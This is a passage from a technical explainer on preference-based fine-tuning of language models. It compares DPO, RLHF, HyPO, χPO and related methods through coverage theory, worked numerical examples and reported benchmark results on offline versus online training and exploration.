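A softmax model gives every response some probability, so the infinite KL is an idealization. If the starting model gives the third response a probability of 10^(−12), the policy (0.724, 0.181, 0.095) has a KL divergence of about 2.5, compared with 0.19 for the optimal policy. Its objective value is therefore finite, though still worse than the optimal policy's.

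The practical problem remains, because nobody has judged almost one response in ten. A dataset of a million comparisons would have about a two-in-a-million chance of including the third response. The accuracy assumption also barely constrains that response's implicit reward. If the reward is too high by 25, the squared error is 625, but with a weight of 10^(−12) it adds less than a billionth to the mean.

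Song and colleagues use the same idea to show that the forward KL can also become arbitrarily large. In their construction, the starting model gives one response a probability of 1/n⁴, and the implicit reward for that response is too high by n. The mean squared error is n²/n⁴ = 1/n², while the forward KL is at least about n/β − 4 log n. With n = 100 and β = 1, the error is 0.0001, but the trained model gives the overrated response almost every time and the forward KL is above 81.

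### The two guarantees

Song and colleagues use two of the coverage conditions from the previous section to bound how far each method can fall short of the optimal policy:

DPO: J(π*) − J(π_DPO) ≤ O(C_global · √ε)

RLHF: J(π*) − J(π_RLHF) ≤ O(C_KL · √ε)

J is the KL-penalized objective, and ε is again the reward's mean squared error. C_global is the largest density ratio over all policies, and C_KL is the largest over policies within a KL divergence of 2R′/β, where R′ is the largest absolute value the reward model can output.

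Both proofs start from the fact that the trained policy is optimal for its own estimated reward r̂. It follows that its shortfall is at most the average of

[r*(y) − r̂(y)] − [r*(y′) − r̂(y′)],

with r* the true reward, y drawn from the optimal policy and y′ from the trained one. The reward error is small on average over the starting model's responses, and a density ratio converts it into an error under these two policies. For DPO, the trained policy could be anywhere, so the proof has to use the largest ratio of all.

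The KL divergence of RLHF's policy from the starting model is at most 2R′/β. The policy's log-ratio to the starting model is r̂/β − log Z, so the KL divergence is the average of r̂/β over the policy's own responses, minus log Z. By Jensen's inequality, log Z is at least the average of r̂/β over the starting model's responses. Both averages lie between −R′/β and R′/β, so they differ by at most 2R′/β.

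C_KL is never larger than C_global, so RLHF's bound is never worse, but it may not be much better. In the example where the third response has a reference probability of 10^(−12), C_global is 10^12. With R′ = 1 and β = 1, RLHF's KL divergence is at most 2, but a policy within that distance can still give the third response a probability of 8%. That makes C_KL about 8 × 10^10, so neither bound is useful.

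The limit on the reward model protects RLHF more directly, and in this example it provides nearly all of the protection. If every learned reward lies between −R′ and R′, the solution π_ref · exp(r̂/β)/Z makes no response more than e^(2R′/β) times as likely as it was under π_ref. That factor is 7.4 here, so the third response's probability stays below 10^(−11).

### Whether it is fair to bound only RLHF's reward

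Song and colleagues acknowledge that RLHF would also fail on their counterexample if the reward model could give the third response an arbitrarily high reward. They consider this unrealistic because developers routinely clip or normalize learned rewards. They do not assume bounded rewards for DPO because, they argue, no natural set of policies has bounded implicit rewards.

If DPO's implicit rewards had a similar bound, much of the difference between DPO and RLHF would disappear. Suppose the implicit rewards of any two responses to a prompt differ by at most V. The trained model cannot make every response more likely, so at least one response must have a density ratio of 1 or less. Every other ratio is then at most e^(V/β), the same form as RLHF's limit.

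Enforcing that bound is much harder for DPO. A reward model outputs one number per response, and a developer can clip that number whenever the language model generates a new response. DPO's implicit reward is β times a sum of log-ratios over tokens, so it can grow with length. If training makes each of 200 tokens e times as likely, the implicit reward rises by 20 at β = 0.1. Bounding it for every possible response would mean checking responses that training never generates. The assumption therefore reflects a real difference between the methods, though largely one in how they represent rewards.

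A bounded reward model can still give its maximum reward to a bad response outside its training data. At β = 0.1 with R′ = 1, the policy could then make that response up to e^20, or nearly 500 million, times as likely. RLHF is therefore also vulnerable to over-optimization, in which the learned reward keeps rising while true quality falls.

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) shows that RLHF and DPO have the same optima, regardless of coverage or the number of comparisons, if both methods can represent the same rewards, optimization is exact, and the model can represent the best policies. This is consistent with Song and colleagues' result, because a reward class as flexible as DPO's implicit rewards would contain a function for each value of m in the three-response example. All of these functions would fit the comparisons equally well, and optimizing the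 wrong one would produce the same bad policy.

Swamy and colleagues favour the explanation that online methods do better because, on many tasks, a good reward function is simpler than a good policy and therefore easier to learn from the same comparisons. They also report experimental evidence that better regularization towards the starting model is not the whole reason, though they say they cannot conclusively rule out its influence.

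That would make ε smaller for RLHF, whereas Song and colleagues compare the methods at equal ε. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives a case where the errors do differ. When the true reward is sparse, RLHF needs significantly fewer samples than DPO to recover a useful reward model. The paper also shows that RLHF, DPO or online DPO can perform best, depending on whether the set of reward models or the set of policies under consideration lacks the right one. Poor coverage is thus one of several sources of the gap, and the separation theorem does not show how much of the gap poor coverage causes in practice.

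### Adding a KL penalty on the model's own responses

Song and colleagues' repair, hybrid preference optimization (HyPO), restores the missing KL penalty. It minimizes

L_DPO + λ · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. At each step, the algorithm computes the DPO loss on a batch of recorded comparisons. It then samples responses from the current model and compares their probabilities under the current and starting models. Responses that have become much more likely than before are pushed back down. Nobody judges the new samples, and there is no reward model.

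In the three-response example, the penalty favors the policy with the lowest KL divergence among those with the same DPO loss. That policy gives the third response a probability of only about 10^(−12). A model that gives it a probability of 9.5% produces it about once in ten samples, with a log-ratio of about 25, so the penalty sharply lowers that probability. If HyPO keeps the KL divergence within 2R′/β, it has the same guarantee as RLHF, with C_KL in place of C_global. Developers don't know the right limit in practice, so they tune λ instead.

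Song and colleagues tested HyPO on TL;DR, a standard summarization task, using Pythia models with 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters. GPT-4 judged the summaries, and the figures are averages over three runs:

| Model | DPO win rate | HyPO win rate | KL with DPO | KL with HyPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion parameters | 42.2% | 46.4% | 45 | 27 |
| 2.8 billion parameters | 44.4% | 50.5% | 69 | 49 |

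HyPO produced better summaries than DPO and stayed closer to the starting model. A KL divergence of 49 is still large for summaries of at most 53 tokens, because it means an average log-ratio of more than 0.9 per token. HyPO also drifted less than DPO when Song and colleagues trained the larger model for five passes over the data instead of one.

A second test compared HyPO and DPO on general chat by training the last four layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 26.0% before training to 30.7% with HyPO and 28.4% with DPO. On MT-Bench, DPO lowered the score from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO left it almost unchanged at 8.09. HyPO also had a length penalty in this test, so the KL penalty may not account for all of the difference.

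HyPO is less simple than DPO and slower to train, because it has to generate responses. Training took four to five hours on the summarization task, compared with one to two for DPO, and 18 hours on the chat task, compared with three. HyPO's win rates on TL;DR were also below those previously reported for PPO. Song and colleagues suggest that a learned reward function may generalize better, an effect their coverage theory does not capture. HyPO can discourage unfamiliar responses, but it doesn't measure whether any of them are good.

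### Changing the penalty while staying offline

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, ask whether over-optimization in offline training comes from missing information or from algorithms that use the available information badly. They argue that the algorithm is partly to blame, because a KL penalty is too weak a form of pessimism, and they replace it with one based on the χ² divergence. Up to constants, this is the average density ratio over the trained model's own responses:

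C^π = E[π(y)/π_ref(y)], with y drawn from π.

The reason for this choice is a short inequality. If e(y) is the reward error on response y, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

Σ π(y) · |e(y)| ≤ √(C^π) · √(Σ π_ref(y) · e(y)²).

The average density ratio thus limits how much a reward error can grow from the starting model to the trained one. The KL divergence can be small even when this ratio is large enough to let the error grow a lot. The policy in the previous section, for example, has a KL divergence of only 0.9 but an average density ratio of at least 2,200.

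χ²-preference optimization (χPO) keeps the DPO loss but replaces each log z with z + log z and clips the resulting margin. Here z is a response's probability under the trained policy divided by its probability under the reference policy. The added z term supplies the χ² penalty. The logarithm is still needed because a χ² penalty alone can drive some probabilities to exactly zero, and DPO could then no longer express the reward in terms of the policy.

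The pair in the explanation of DPO had log-ratios of +2 and −3, with β = 0.1. χPO adds the density ratios, 7.39 and 0.05, to these log-ratios, which raises the margin from 0.5 to 0.1 · [(7.39 + 2) − (0.05 − 3)] = 1.23 and the implied preference probability from 62% to 77%. Because the same movement away from the starting model produces a larger margin, χPO needs less movement to fit a given preference.

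### What χPO does with a misleading dataset

Huang and colleagues illustrate the difference with four responses. For a dataset of n comparisons, the starting model gives a "safe" response a probability of 1/2, two rare responses 1/(2n) each, and a fourth response the rest. The safe response is worth 0.5 and the fourth is worth 0. One of the rare responses is worth 1 and the other 0, but the learner does not know which.

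When n = 1,000, about 14% of datasets contain neither rare response. The learner then cannot tell them apart and may fit a reward function that favours the worthless one. With that reward function and β = 0.05, the KL-regularized policy that DPO would learn gives the worthless response a probability of 96% and the safe response 4%. The χPO policy, using the same mistaken reward function, gives the worthless response about 0.5% and the safe response about 99.4%.

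DPO has made the best response in the dataset much less likely than it was before training. Huang and colleagues connect this to reports that DPO can reduce the probabilities of both chosen and rejected responses. A larger β would keep DPO closer to the starting model but also prevent useful improvements. Using a slightly extended example, they prove that no value of β lets DPO match χPO's rate of learning.

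In this example, χPO's caution lowers its reward if the fitted reward function happens to favour the valuable response. The KL-regularized policy then earns an average reward of 0.98, compared with 0.50 for χPO. If the function favours the worthless response, the KL-regularized policy earns 0.02 and χPO still earns 0.50. If the two cases are equally likely, both methods average about 0.5, so χPO removes the variation between cases without improving the average. χPO does better on average if the learner tends to select overrated responses, as it often does where data are thin.

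### The guarantee and its conditions

χPO's guarantee requires coverage of only the policy it competes with. For a suitable β, its shortfall in reward relative to any policy π* is at most on the order of

V · e^(2R) · √(C^(π*) · log(|Π|/δ) / n),

with probability at least 1 − δ. R is the range of the true reward, V bounds the difference between any two implicit rewards, and |Π| is the number of policies under consideration. The number of comparisons needed therefore grows in proportion to the average density ratio of π*, and poor coverage of other policies does not matter.

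This result has two limitations. The best β depends on C^(π*), which nobody knows in advance. β can be set without knowing C^(π*), but the bound is then proportional to C^(π*) instead of its square root. The bound also contains the factor e^(2R), which grows from about 7 when R = 1 to about 22,000 when R = 5. Huang and colleagues describe this growth as intrinsic to the Bradley–Terry model.

The bound V matters most for the three-response example, because χPO's changed loss does not by itself determine the third response's probability. With β = 1, the policies (0.67, 0.33, 0) and (0.36, 0.14, 0.50) both fit the 80% preference. The limit on that probability comes from the assumption that implicit rewards differ by at most V, which is close to the assumption that Song and colleagues made for RLHF but not for DPO.

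χPO gets much more out of the assumption, however. With V = 2 and β = 0.1, DPO's density ratios could still reach e^20, or nearly 500 million. Under χPO, z + log z can be at most 21, so no ratio exceeds about 18.

Huang and colleagues say that developers can measure and control V, but acknowledge that limiting it for a whole class of policies may be impractical, since it means checking every pair of responses. Their alternative avoids V by fitting a separate, bounded reward model and optimizing a policy against it with a χ² penalty. This gives up DPO's main convenience, because it again requires a reward model and a policy optimizer such as PPO.

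The guarantee also depends on preferences following the Bradley–Terry model. If preferences can be circular, the natural goal is a policy that no other policy beats on average. Huang and colleagues prove that data covering one such policy is then not enough. They construct two problems and show that any offline algorithm has an error of at least 1/8 on at least one of them, however many comparisons it receives.

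In their experiments, Huang and colleagues trained a Pythia model with about one billion parameters on TL;DR, with GPT-4o as the judge:

| β | Passes over the data | DPO win rate | χPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 55.8% | 56.5% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 50.3% | 56.1% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 38.0% | 48.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 14.7% | 50.6% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 3.4% | 52.8% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 0.5% | 51.6% |

In the first row, the standard setting for DPO, the difference is well within the standard errors. χPO's advantage is that it still works with long training and weak regularization, which ruin DPO. The comparison somewhat favours χPO, because Huang and colleagues tuned two extra parameters for it. In five of the six settings they also used a milder penalty, based on the fourth root of the density ratio, because the full ratio could make training unstable. The milder version has a similar guarantee but in theory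 learns more slowly.

### Adding an imitation term

A simpler offline fix adds a loss term that favors keeping the chosen responses likely. In the three-response example, this term is a multiple of −log m. It is lowest at m = 1, so it pushes the third response's probability toward zero.

Adding the imitation term to DPO doesn't solve the problem in the four-response example. When the data contain neither rare response, the policy that favours the valuable one and the policy that favours the worthless one give every response in the dataset the same probability. The imitation term is therefore equal for both and can't help the learner choose between them. Huang and colleagues prove that DPO with this term has no guarantee under single-policy coverage unless the set of reward functions is convex, meaning it contains every weighted average of its members. A set of neural networks generally isn't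 convex.

*Provably Mitigating Corruption, Overoptimization, and Verbosity Simultaneously in Offline and Online RLHF/DPO* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces DPO-COV, which uses such an imitation term as its form of pessimism. DPO-COV also estimates an error for each preference label, to allow for mistaken or malicious labelling, and penalizes long responses. Its shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√N for N comparisons, up to logarithmic factors, provided the total label error is small and the data cover both the optimal policy and the chosen responses. The theorem requires bounded rewards and a convex set of reward functions, so Huang and colleagues' objection applies to it.

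Chen and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on a preference dataset called Argilla-DPO-Mix-7K and measured length-controlled win rates against a version of GPT-4:

| Method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| DPO-COV, with all three additions | 7.61% |
| DPO with the length penalty only | 7.30% |
| DPO with label-error estimates only | 7.04% |
| DPO | 6.29% |
| DPO with pessimism only | 5.50% |
| Starting model | 4.92% |

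Pessimism on its own did worse than ordinary DPO. The full method did best, but Chen and colleagues did not test the other two additions together without pessimism, so the result does not show that pessimism contributed to the gain. The differences are also small, and the paper reports no error bars.

Offline repairs of this kind may also make the model worse on prompts that the starting model already handles well. Hu and colleagues studied a broad family of losses that compare a function of the chosen response's density ratio with the same function of the rejected one's. The family includes DPO, IPO and, apart from its clipping, χPO. They prove, under fairly mild assumptions about the data, that if such a loss improves the model on prompts where the starting model is poor, it also moves the model away from the ideal policy on prompts where the starting model was already ideal. The loss applies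 the same regularization to both kinds of prompt, and for almost any preference data, moving away from the starting model can reduce the loss further.

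## How offline training can reach good responses its data lack

When a preference loss moves probability away from the responses in its dataset, how the model represents responses determines where that probability goes. If responses share features, training on a comparison between two of them can raise the probability of a better response that isn't in the dataset.

### Extrapolation through shared features

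Song and colleagues apply DPO to the example that illustrated feature coverage. Its three responses have features (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1), and the data compare only the first two. The policy is a softmax over a weighted sum of the features, π(y) ∝ exp(w · φ(y)), and initially gives each response probability 1/3. They print the reward's weights on the two features as (10, 1), but these would make the third response, which is missing from the data, the worst of the three and lower its probability. Their conclusion requires weights of (1, 10), which give rewards of 1, 5.5 and 10.

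Because the features change in equal steps, any policy of this form satisfies

π(y₃)/π(y₂) = π(y₂)/π(y₁).

With enough comparisons, DPO learns that the second response's reward is 4.5 higher than the first's. At β = 4.5, it therefore sets log(π(y₂)/π(y₁)) to 4.5/4.5 = 1, which makes the second response e times as likely as the first. The third must then be e times as likely as the second. Dividing 1, e and e² by their sum gives probabilities of about 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67.

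Both responses in the dataset, even the preferred one, have become less likely, while the best response, which never appears in the data, has become twice as likely. Song and colleagues offer this to explain why DPO can improve a model while lowering the probabilities of both chosen and rejected responses. In Huang and colleagues' four-response example, both probabilities also fell when DPO went wrong, so we can't tell from such a fall whether training is succeeding.

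Song and colleagues also simulated a larger version with 100 responses, each described by 16 features. They drew the features of 99 responses at random, scaled so that each response's absolute values added up to 1, and set the last response's features to (1, 0, 0, …). The reward weight on the first feature was 5 and the others lay between −2 and 2, so the last response had the highest possible reward, 5. The dataset had 10,000 comparisons among the first 50 responses only. As DPO trained, the average log-probability of a sample of preferred responses fell while the probability of the unseen best response rose. Online training against a learned reward model had the same effect.

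In their simulation with 500 unrelated responses, by contrast, the unseen half gained probability regardless of quality. The number of unknowns explains the difference. With shared features, the learner has to estimate only 16 weights, and the first 50 responses vary in all 16 directions. When the responses are unrelated, it has to estimate 500 separate rewards from comparisons that involve only 250 responses. The simulation with features also gave the learner the right features and a reward that was exactly linear in them. A language model learns its own features, and nobody knows in advance whether human preferences stay linear in those features beyond the data.

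### Learning from pairs of weak responses

Experiments show that this kind of extrapolation occurs in language models. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) propose that a model can improve by learning the difference between two responses even when both are worse than what it already produces. Training the model to prefer the better response to the other would then improve it, even though training it to imitate the better response would make it worse.

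Their simplest test counted bold section headings. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct averaged 5.9 per response before training, and the training responses had only two or three:

| Training | Headings in the training responses | Headings per response afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 5.9 |
| Imitation | 3 | 4.4 |
| Imitation | 2 | 2.9 |
| DPO | 3 preferred to 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO | 2 preferred to 3 | 1.1 |
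| DPO | 3 preferred to 3 | 6.1 |

The model learned that more headings are better and went far beyond the three in its best examples, eventually turning nearly every word into a heading. The reversed and equal pairs show that the direction of the preference caused the increase, but the data did not indicate how many headings were too many.

In a realistic test, Geng and colleagues replaced the preference data for the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model. The original recipe generated responses with models of up to about 70 billion parameters and paid roughly $10,000 for GPT-4o to judge them. The replacement used one small model for every chosen response and a still smaller model from the same family for every rejected one, with no judge. The starting model was the imitation-trained version of Tülu 3, which averaged 57.2 on 11 benchmarks:

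| Preference data | Average score of the model behind the chosen responses | Average score after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 data | – | 63.0 |

The best small pair matched the original data, but it is less clear evidence of extrapolation because its 3-billion-parameter Qwen model was slightly better than the student on average and scored twice as high on the MATH benchmark (63.1 against 31.2). The Llama pair is clearer evidence on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. The larger Llama model scored 75.7% and the student 76.0%, yet DPO raised the student to 81.5%. Imitating the weak responses instead lowered the student's score to 46.4%, according to Geng and Lambert (2026), in *Research in the Wild*.

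These gains show that offline training can produce better responses than those in its data. They are weaker evidence that it can produce responses that had negligible probability under the starting model. A model that already solves 76% of a set of problems probably solves many of the others on some attempts, so DPO may have made good responses more common without producing new kinds of response. The heading experiment probably moved the model further from its original behaviour, but the new behaviour was useless.

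Geng and colleagues tried all 21 pairings of seven Qwen 2.5 models. The student's performance rose with the gap in judged quality between the paired models up to about 0.55 points on a five-point scale, then levelled off. Two pairings, which preferred the 72-billion-parameter model's responses over those of the 32- and 14-billion ones, made the student worse. They suggest this happened because training lowered the probability of rejected responses that were much better than the student's own, but they leave open which properties of a difference between responses make it useful.

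### Why a difference can point in the right direction

Geng and colleagues prove a version of the hypothesis for a simple classifier. The correct label for an input depends on which side of a plane it falls, so each classifier amounts to a direction θ. Its accuracy is 1 − (angle between θ and the true direction θ*)/π. A student learns to prefer the labels of one teacher, θ_c, to those of a less accurate teacher, θ_r. If all the vectors have length 1, the average update is proportional to

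θ_c − θ_r.

This difference always has a positive component along θ*, even if both teachers are worse than the student, because θ_c is closer to θ* than θ_r is. The rest of the update comes from the teachers' errors, and it is most harmful when it lines up with the student's errors. Random errors are nearly perpendicular to each other in high dimensions, so they seldom line up. For a student with 80% accuracy and teachers with 70% and 60%, Geng and colleagues calculate that at least 90% of teacher pairs can improve the student once there are more than 2,000 dimensions.

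In that example, if the three models' errors are exactly perpendicular, adding the right multiple of θ_c − θ_r, about 0.08, raises the student's accuracy only from 80% to 80.2%. Larger multiples eventually reduce it towards 57%, which is worse than either teacher. The theorem therefore guarantees a gain only for a suitable amount of training, which depends on the unknown θ*.

The assumption of random errors is also doubtful for language models, since two models may differ consistently in ways that have nothing to do with quality. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, work out what happens when one pair of models supplies the whole dataset. Suppose that a share p_c of the larger model's responses have some irrelevant feature, such as bullet points, and a share p_r of the smaller model's do. Someone who saw only that feature could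 identify the chosen response with probability

½ + ½ · |p_c − p_r|.

With shares of 80% and 30%, the figure is 75%. A larger dataset from the same two models would not change this, so a preference for bullet points would still seem to explain the labels well.

Curci and colleagues found such shortcuts in the length and formatting of real preference pairs. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model gave longer responses than the 0.6-billion-parameter version 82% of the time. On GSM8K problems, a classifier that saw only formatting scored 83% at separating chosen from rejected responses for one pair of models and 100% for another, compared with 50% for guessing. Training OLMo 2 1B on the original dataset, which had responses from many models and used a language model as judge, raised its average score on four benchmarks by 4.8 points. Training it on data from single pairs of models lowered that score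 by 0.1 points on average.

Geng and colleagues had found the opposite on the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2, where a single Qwen pair matched the original preference data (55.0 against 54.8). The two studies used different students, generators and benchmarks, so it is unclear which difference explains the conflicting results. Curci and colleagues drew responses from nine models, still without a judge, rather than removing the stylistic features to test their effect directly. The average gain rose for three of the four students they trained, including Gemma 2 2B, where it went from 0.8 to 2.0 points.

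Results on reasoning tasks are also hard to interpret. In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Nemotron model on pairs of mathematical solutions, one labeled as preferred. All four combinations of correct and incorrect solutions raised its score from about 71.1% to between 71.9% and 73.0%. Preferring correct solutions to incorrect ones helped most, but even the reverse helped. Lee and colleagues conclude that much of the signal lies in the quality of the reasoning rather than the final answer. Alternatively, part of the gain may not depend on which response is labeled as preferred, although that would conflict with Geng and colleagues' finding that training on reversed pairs made the model worse.

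Developers have nevertheless adopted the method. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on a family of open models, describes 200,000 prompts with chosen responses from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and rejected ones from the 0.6-billion version. Further training to imitate the larger model's responses had made Olmo 3 worse, but training it to prefer them to the smaller model's responses helped. For the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, DPO raised the score on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition from 57.6% to 62.7% and on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, from 67.8% to 75.1%, but lowered it on MATH from 94.4% to 92.4%. The chosen responses were probably not weak, since even the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 67.8% on AIME 2025. The result shows that preference pairs can improve a model after imitation has stopped helping, but it does not show that Olmo 3 surpassed the responses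 it was trained on.

### Distillation as borrowed exploration

A more direct way to obtain a missing behaviour is to add it to the dataset. In distillation, a student model trains on a teacher model's responses, usually by imitation. The teacher may have explored a great deal, even though the student does not explore at all.

The mathematics shows why this helps with rare responses. Suppose that only one response, y*, earns a reward of 1 and every other response earns 0. The average gradient in online training, leaving out any KL penalty, is

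Σ π(y) · r(y) · ∇log π(y) = π(y*) · ∇log π(y*).

Imitating y* gives the gradient ∇log π(y*), without the factor π(y*) that scales the response's average contribution to the gradient in online training. If the student assigns y* a probability of 10^(−12), the average gradient from imitation is a trillion times as large. Imitation can therefore raise the probability of y* from the first step, even though online training would almost never sample it.

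Most of the reasoning ability in Olmo 3's imitation stage came from this kind of data. Its roughly 2.3 million examples include responses from QwQ-32B and from DeepSeek-R1, which was itself trained with large-scale online reinforcement learning. For one set of Python problems, the developers drew up to 16 responses per prompt from QwQ-32B and kept only those that passed automatically generated tests. If a teacher solves a problem on 20% of its attempts, 16 attempts have a 97% chance of including a correct solution. The student trains only on the responses that passed, so its dataset can be better than the teacher's typical output. This sampling and checking is exploration that the developers did before training the student.

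Imitation depends on a good enough teacher. Geng and colleagues found that imitating Qwen 2.5 models improved their student only when the teacher was stronger than the student, and that the gain grew with the teacher's strength. Lee and colleagues saw the same contrast on mathematics, where imitating DeepSeek-R1 helped but imitating a weaker 7-billion-parameter model hurt. DPO gave similar gains with pairs from either source, even though only the DeepSeek-R1 pairs had verified answers.

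Distillation can teach a student a behaviour it would almost never have sampled, but the field as a whole still needs exploration, because a teacher or person must find the behaviour before a student can imitate it. Weak pairs reduce the dependence on a capable teacher, since the teachers can be worse than the student. They indicate a direction of improvement, but they don't show how far the student can move in that direction before it stops improving.

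### Whether generalization makes exploration unnecessary

Good generalization arguably removes the need to explore. Online training relies on generalization too, since even a large run samples only a tiny fraction of possible responses. If a network's features capture what people value, a fixed dataset might be enough to determine the best response, as it is in the three-response example.

The difficulty is that the same dataset is compatible with other rewards. Suppose the third response is really worth 1 instead of 10, so that quality peaks at the second response. The comparisons involve only the first two responses, whose rewards are still 1 and 5.5, so the data and the trained policy are exactly the same as before. The consequences are different:

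| True rewards | Average reward before training | Average reward after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 5.5, 10 | 5.5 | 8.1 |
| 1, 5.5, 1 | 2.5 | 2.1 |

No calculation on the recorded comparisons can distinguish these cases, and neither can testing on held-out comparisons from the same source, because they also leave out the third response. A learner could favour the first case because a straight line is simpler. Such assumptions are often right, but the learner would then be relying on an assumption instead of evidence.

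In Curci and colleagues' experiments, the share of pairs that the trained model ranked correctly was about 27% higher with single-pair data than with the original data, but the benchmark results were worse. A developer who looked only at how well the model fitted the preferences would have chosen the wrong dataset.

In practice, developers notice bad extrapolation by running the trained model. The Olmo 3 team chose the learning rate and the amount of preference data by comparing benchmark scores, and found that stopping early was important. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models*, used weak pairs to train Qwen3-8B for multi-step search. DPO reduced the share of correctly formatted outputs from 97% to 83%, so they switched to a loss that also imitates the chosen responses, which brought the share back to 97%. Combining what Qwen3-8B had learned separately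 from four pairs of models then raised its average score by 7.3 points. Each training run was offline, but between runs the developers scored new responses and changed the method accordingly. This feedback can rule out a bad setting, though it is much coarser than a judgement on each new response.

In the three-response example, a few comparisons between the second and third responses would be enough to test the guess. People would prefer the third about 99% of the time if it is worth 10, and about 1% if it is worth 1. The trained model already produces the third response in two out of three samples, so training on fresh judgements of its own output would provide this test almost immediately. Kim and colleagues prove a more general version of this advantage for online DPO. Under their assumptions, and with large enough batches, each update improves coverage around the target policy and makes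 the next round of data more informative.

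## Sampling from the current model and deliberate exploration

Fresh judgements of a model's own output correct the reward estimates for responses it already gives, and can also show how good previously unjudged responses are. On-policy sampling, which draws responses from the current model, guarantees only the first benefit. If the model always gives the same response to a prompt, on-policy sampling will never find a better one.

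Discovering new responses requires exploration, which can be passive or active. Passive exploration relies only on the randomness of ordinary sampling, while active exploration deliberately seeks responses that are uncertain or unlike those already tried. Most methods called "online" combine on-policy sampling with passive exploration. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, put PPO and online DPO in this category, and Li, Oh and Li (2025), in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, describe standard online RLHF in the same terms. GRPO also belongs in this category, because drawing 16 answers to a problem instead of two improves the chance of finding a good one but doesn't direct the search towards untried answers.

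### How one batch improves the next

Even without active exploration, on-policy sampling can need far less data than offline training. Kim and colleagues explain this by tracking how coverage changes during training, whereas earlier theory mostly treats it as fixed. They assume a softmax policy,

π_θ(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(θ · φ(y)),

where φ(y) lists the features of response y. The starting model has θ = 0 and the target policy has θ = θ*. In each round, online DPO draws n pairs of responses from the current model, an annotator labels them, and the algorithm fits the policy to the new pairs.

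Let r be the distance from the current θ to θ*, and let C(r) be the worst feature coverage of the target by any policy within that distance. A policy covers itself perfectly, so C(0) = 1, and C(r) never exceeds e^(2r). Leaving out factors for the number of features and the scale of the rewards, the distance after the next round is at most about

r_new = √(C(r)/n).

Moving closer to the target improves coverage, and better coverage makes the next batch more informative. Suppose that coverage is as poor as the limit allows and that the starting model is at a distance of 3.45, which makes C equal to 1,000. With 4,000 comparisons per round, training goes as follows:

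| Round | Coverage before the round | Distance after the round | Comparisons so far | Comparisons needed offline for that distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.50 | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| 2 | 2.7 | 0.026 | 8,000 | 1.5 million |
| 3 | 1.05 | 0.016 | 12,000 | 3.8 million |

The first round is no better than offline training, because its data come from the starting model. The second is far better, because the model is now close enough to the target to produce informative pairs. After the third round, the model's distance from the target settles near 1/√n, and only larger batches can reduce it. Kim and colleagues suggest collecting more samples early in training, when coverage is poor, and again at the end, when precision matters.

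They summarize the difference as about C · ln(1/ε) comparisons for on-policy training against at least C/ε² for offline training, where ε is the distance from the target that training must reach. With C = 1,000 and ε = 0.01, that is roughly 4,600 against 10 million, with constants omitted. The full result gives a smaller gap at this precision, because the on-policy total is the larger of C · ln(R/ε) and R²/ε², where R is the greatest distance the theory allows between the starting model and the target. Coverage of 1,000 is possible only if R is at least 3.45, which makes R²/ε² about 119,000. On-policy training then needs about 80 times fewer comparisons than offline training, rather than the 2,000 times fewer implied by the summary.

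The result assumes that the target has the softmax form above, with features that vary in every direction under it, and that the annotator labels pairs exactly as the Bradley–Terry model prescribes. If the annotator's preferences are wrong, training converges on those wrong preferences. Each batch must also be large enough, which at the start means at least on the order of C comparisons. Poor coverage by the starting model therefore still raises the number of comparisons on-policy training needs at the start, but not the number it needs for each later gain in precision. The offline bound assumes that the pairs come from the starting model, so offline training on pairs from a better source could need fewer.

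Kim and colleagues tested online DPO on summarization with a Pythia model, using a learned reward model as the annotator. The summaries kept improving over five rounds of online DPO, while an offline model trained for five passes over the first round's data got worse after the first pass. On general chat, three online rounds raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 32.0% to 39.8%, 43.2% and then 45.4%, while three offline passes reached 41.3%. The theory predicts this pattern, but the online model in the summarization test received five times as many labelled pairs, so that test does not show that on-policy training needs fewer labels.

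### When ordinary sampling does not find the answer

Coverage can improve only if the first batch contains some information about the target. Suppose a prompt has two possible responses. The starting model gives A almost every time and B once in a million samples, but B's reward is higher by 1. With β = 0.05, the ideal policy multiplies the odds of B over A by e^20, or about 485 million, so it gives B 99.8% of the time.

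Online DPO draws two responses per round, and at first both are nearly always A. The DPO loss on two identical responses is always log 2, so they provide no gradient. The model therefore doesn't change until B appears, which takes about half a million pairs on average. Until then, sampling from the current model doesn't help, because it is identical to the starting model.

Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024) proved a general version of this in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*. For any small enough β, they construct a starting model from which online DPO can remain at least 1/8 below the best objective value for ½ · exp(1/(8β)) rounds, with one preference pair collected per round. This is about 6 rounds at β = 0.05 and about 134,000 at β = 0.01. The same argument applies to offline DPO, and they note that RLHF with PPO also fails when the starting model's coverage is this poor. They distinguish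 this problem from the familiar gap between offline and on-policy methods.

Foster and colleagues express the limit in terms of coverage. Online DPO can need on the order of

min{C, exp(R_max/β)}

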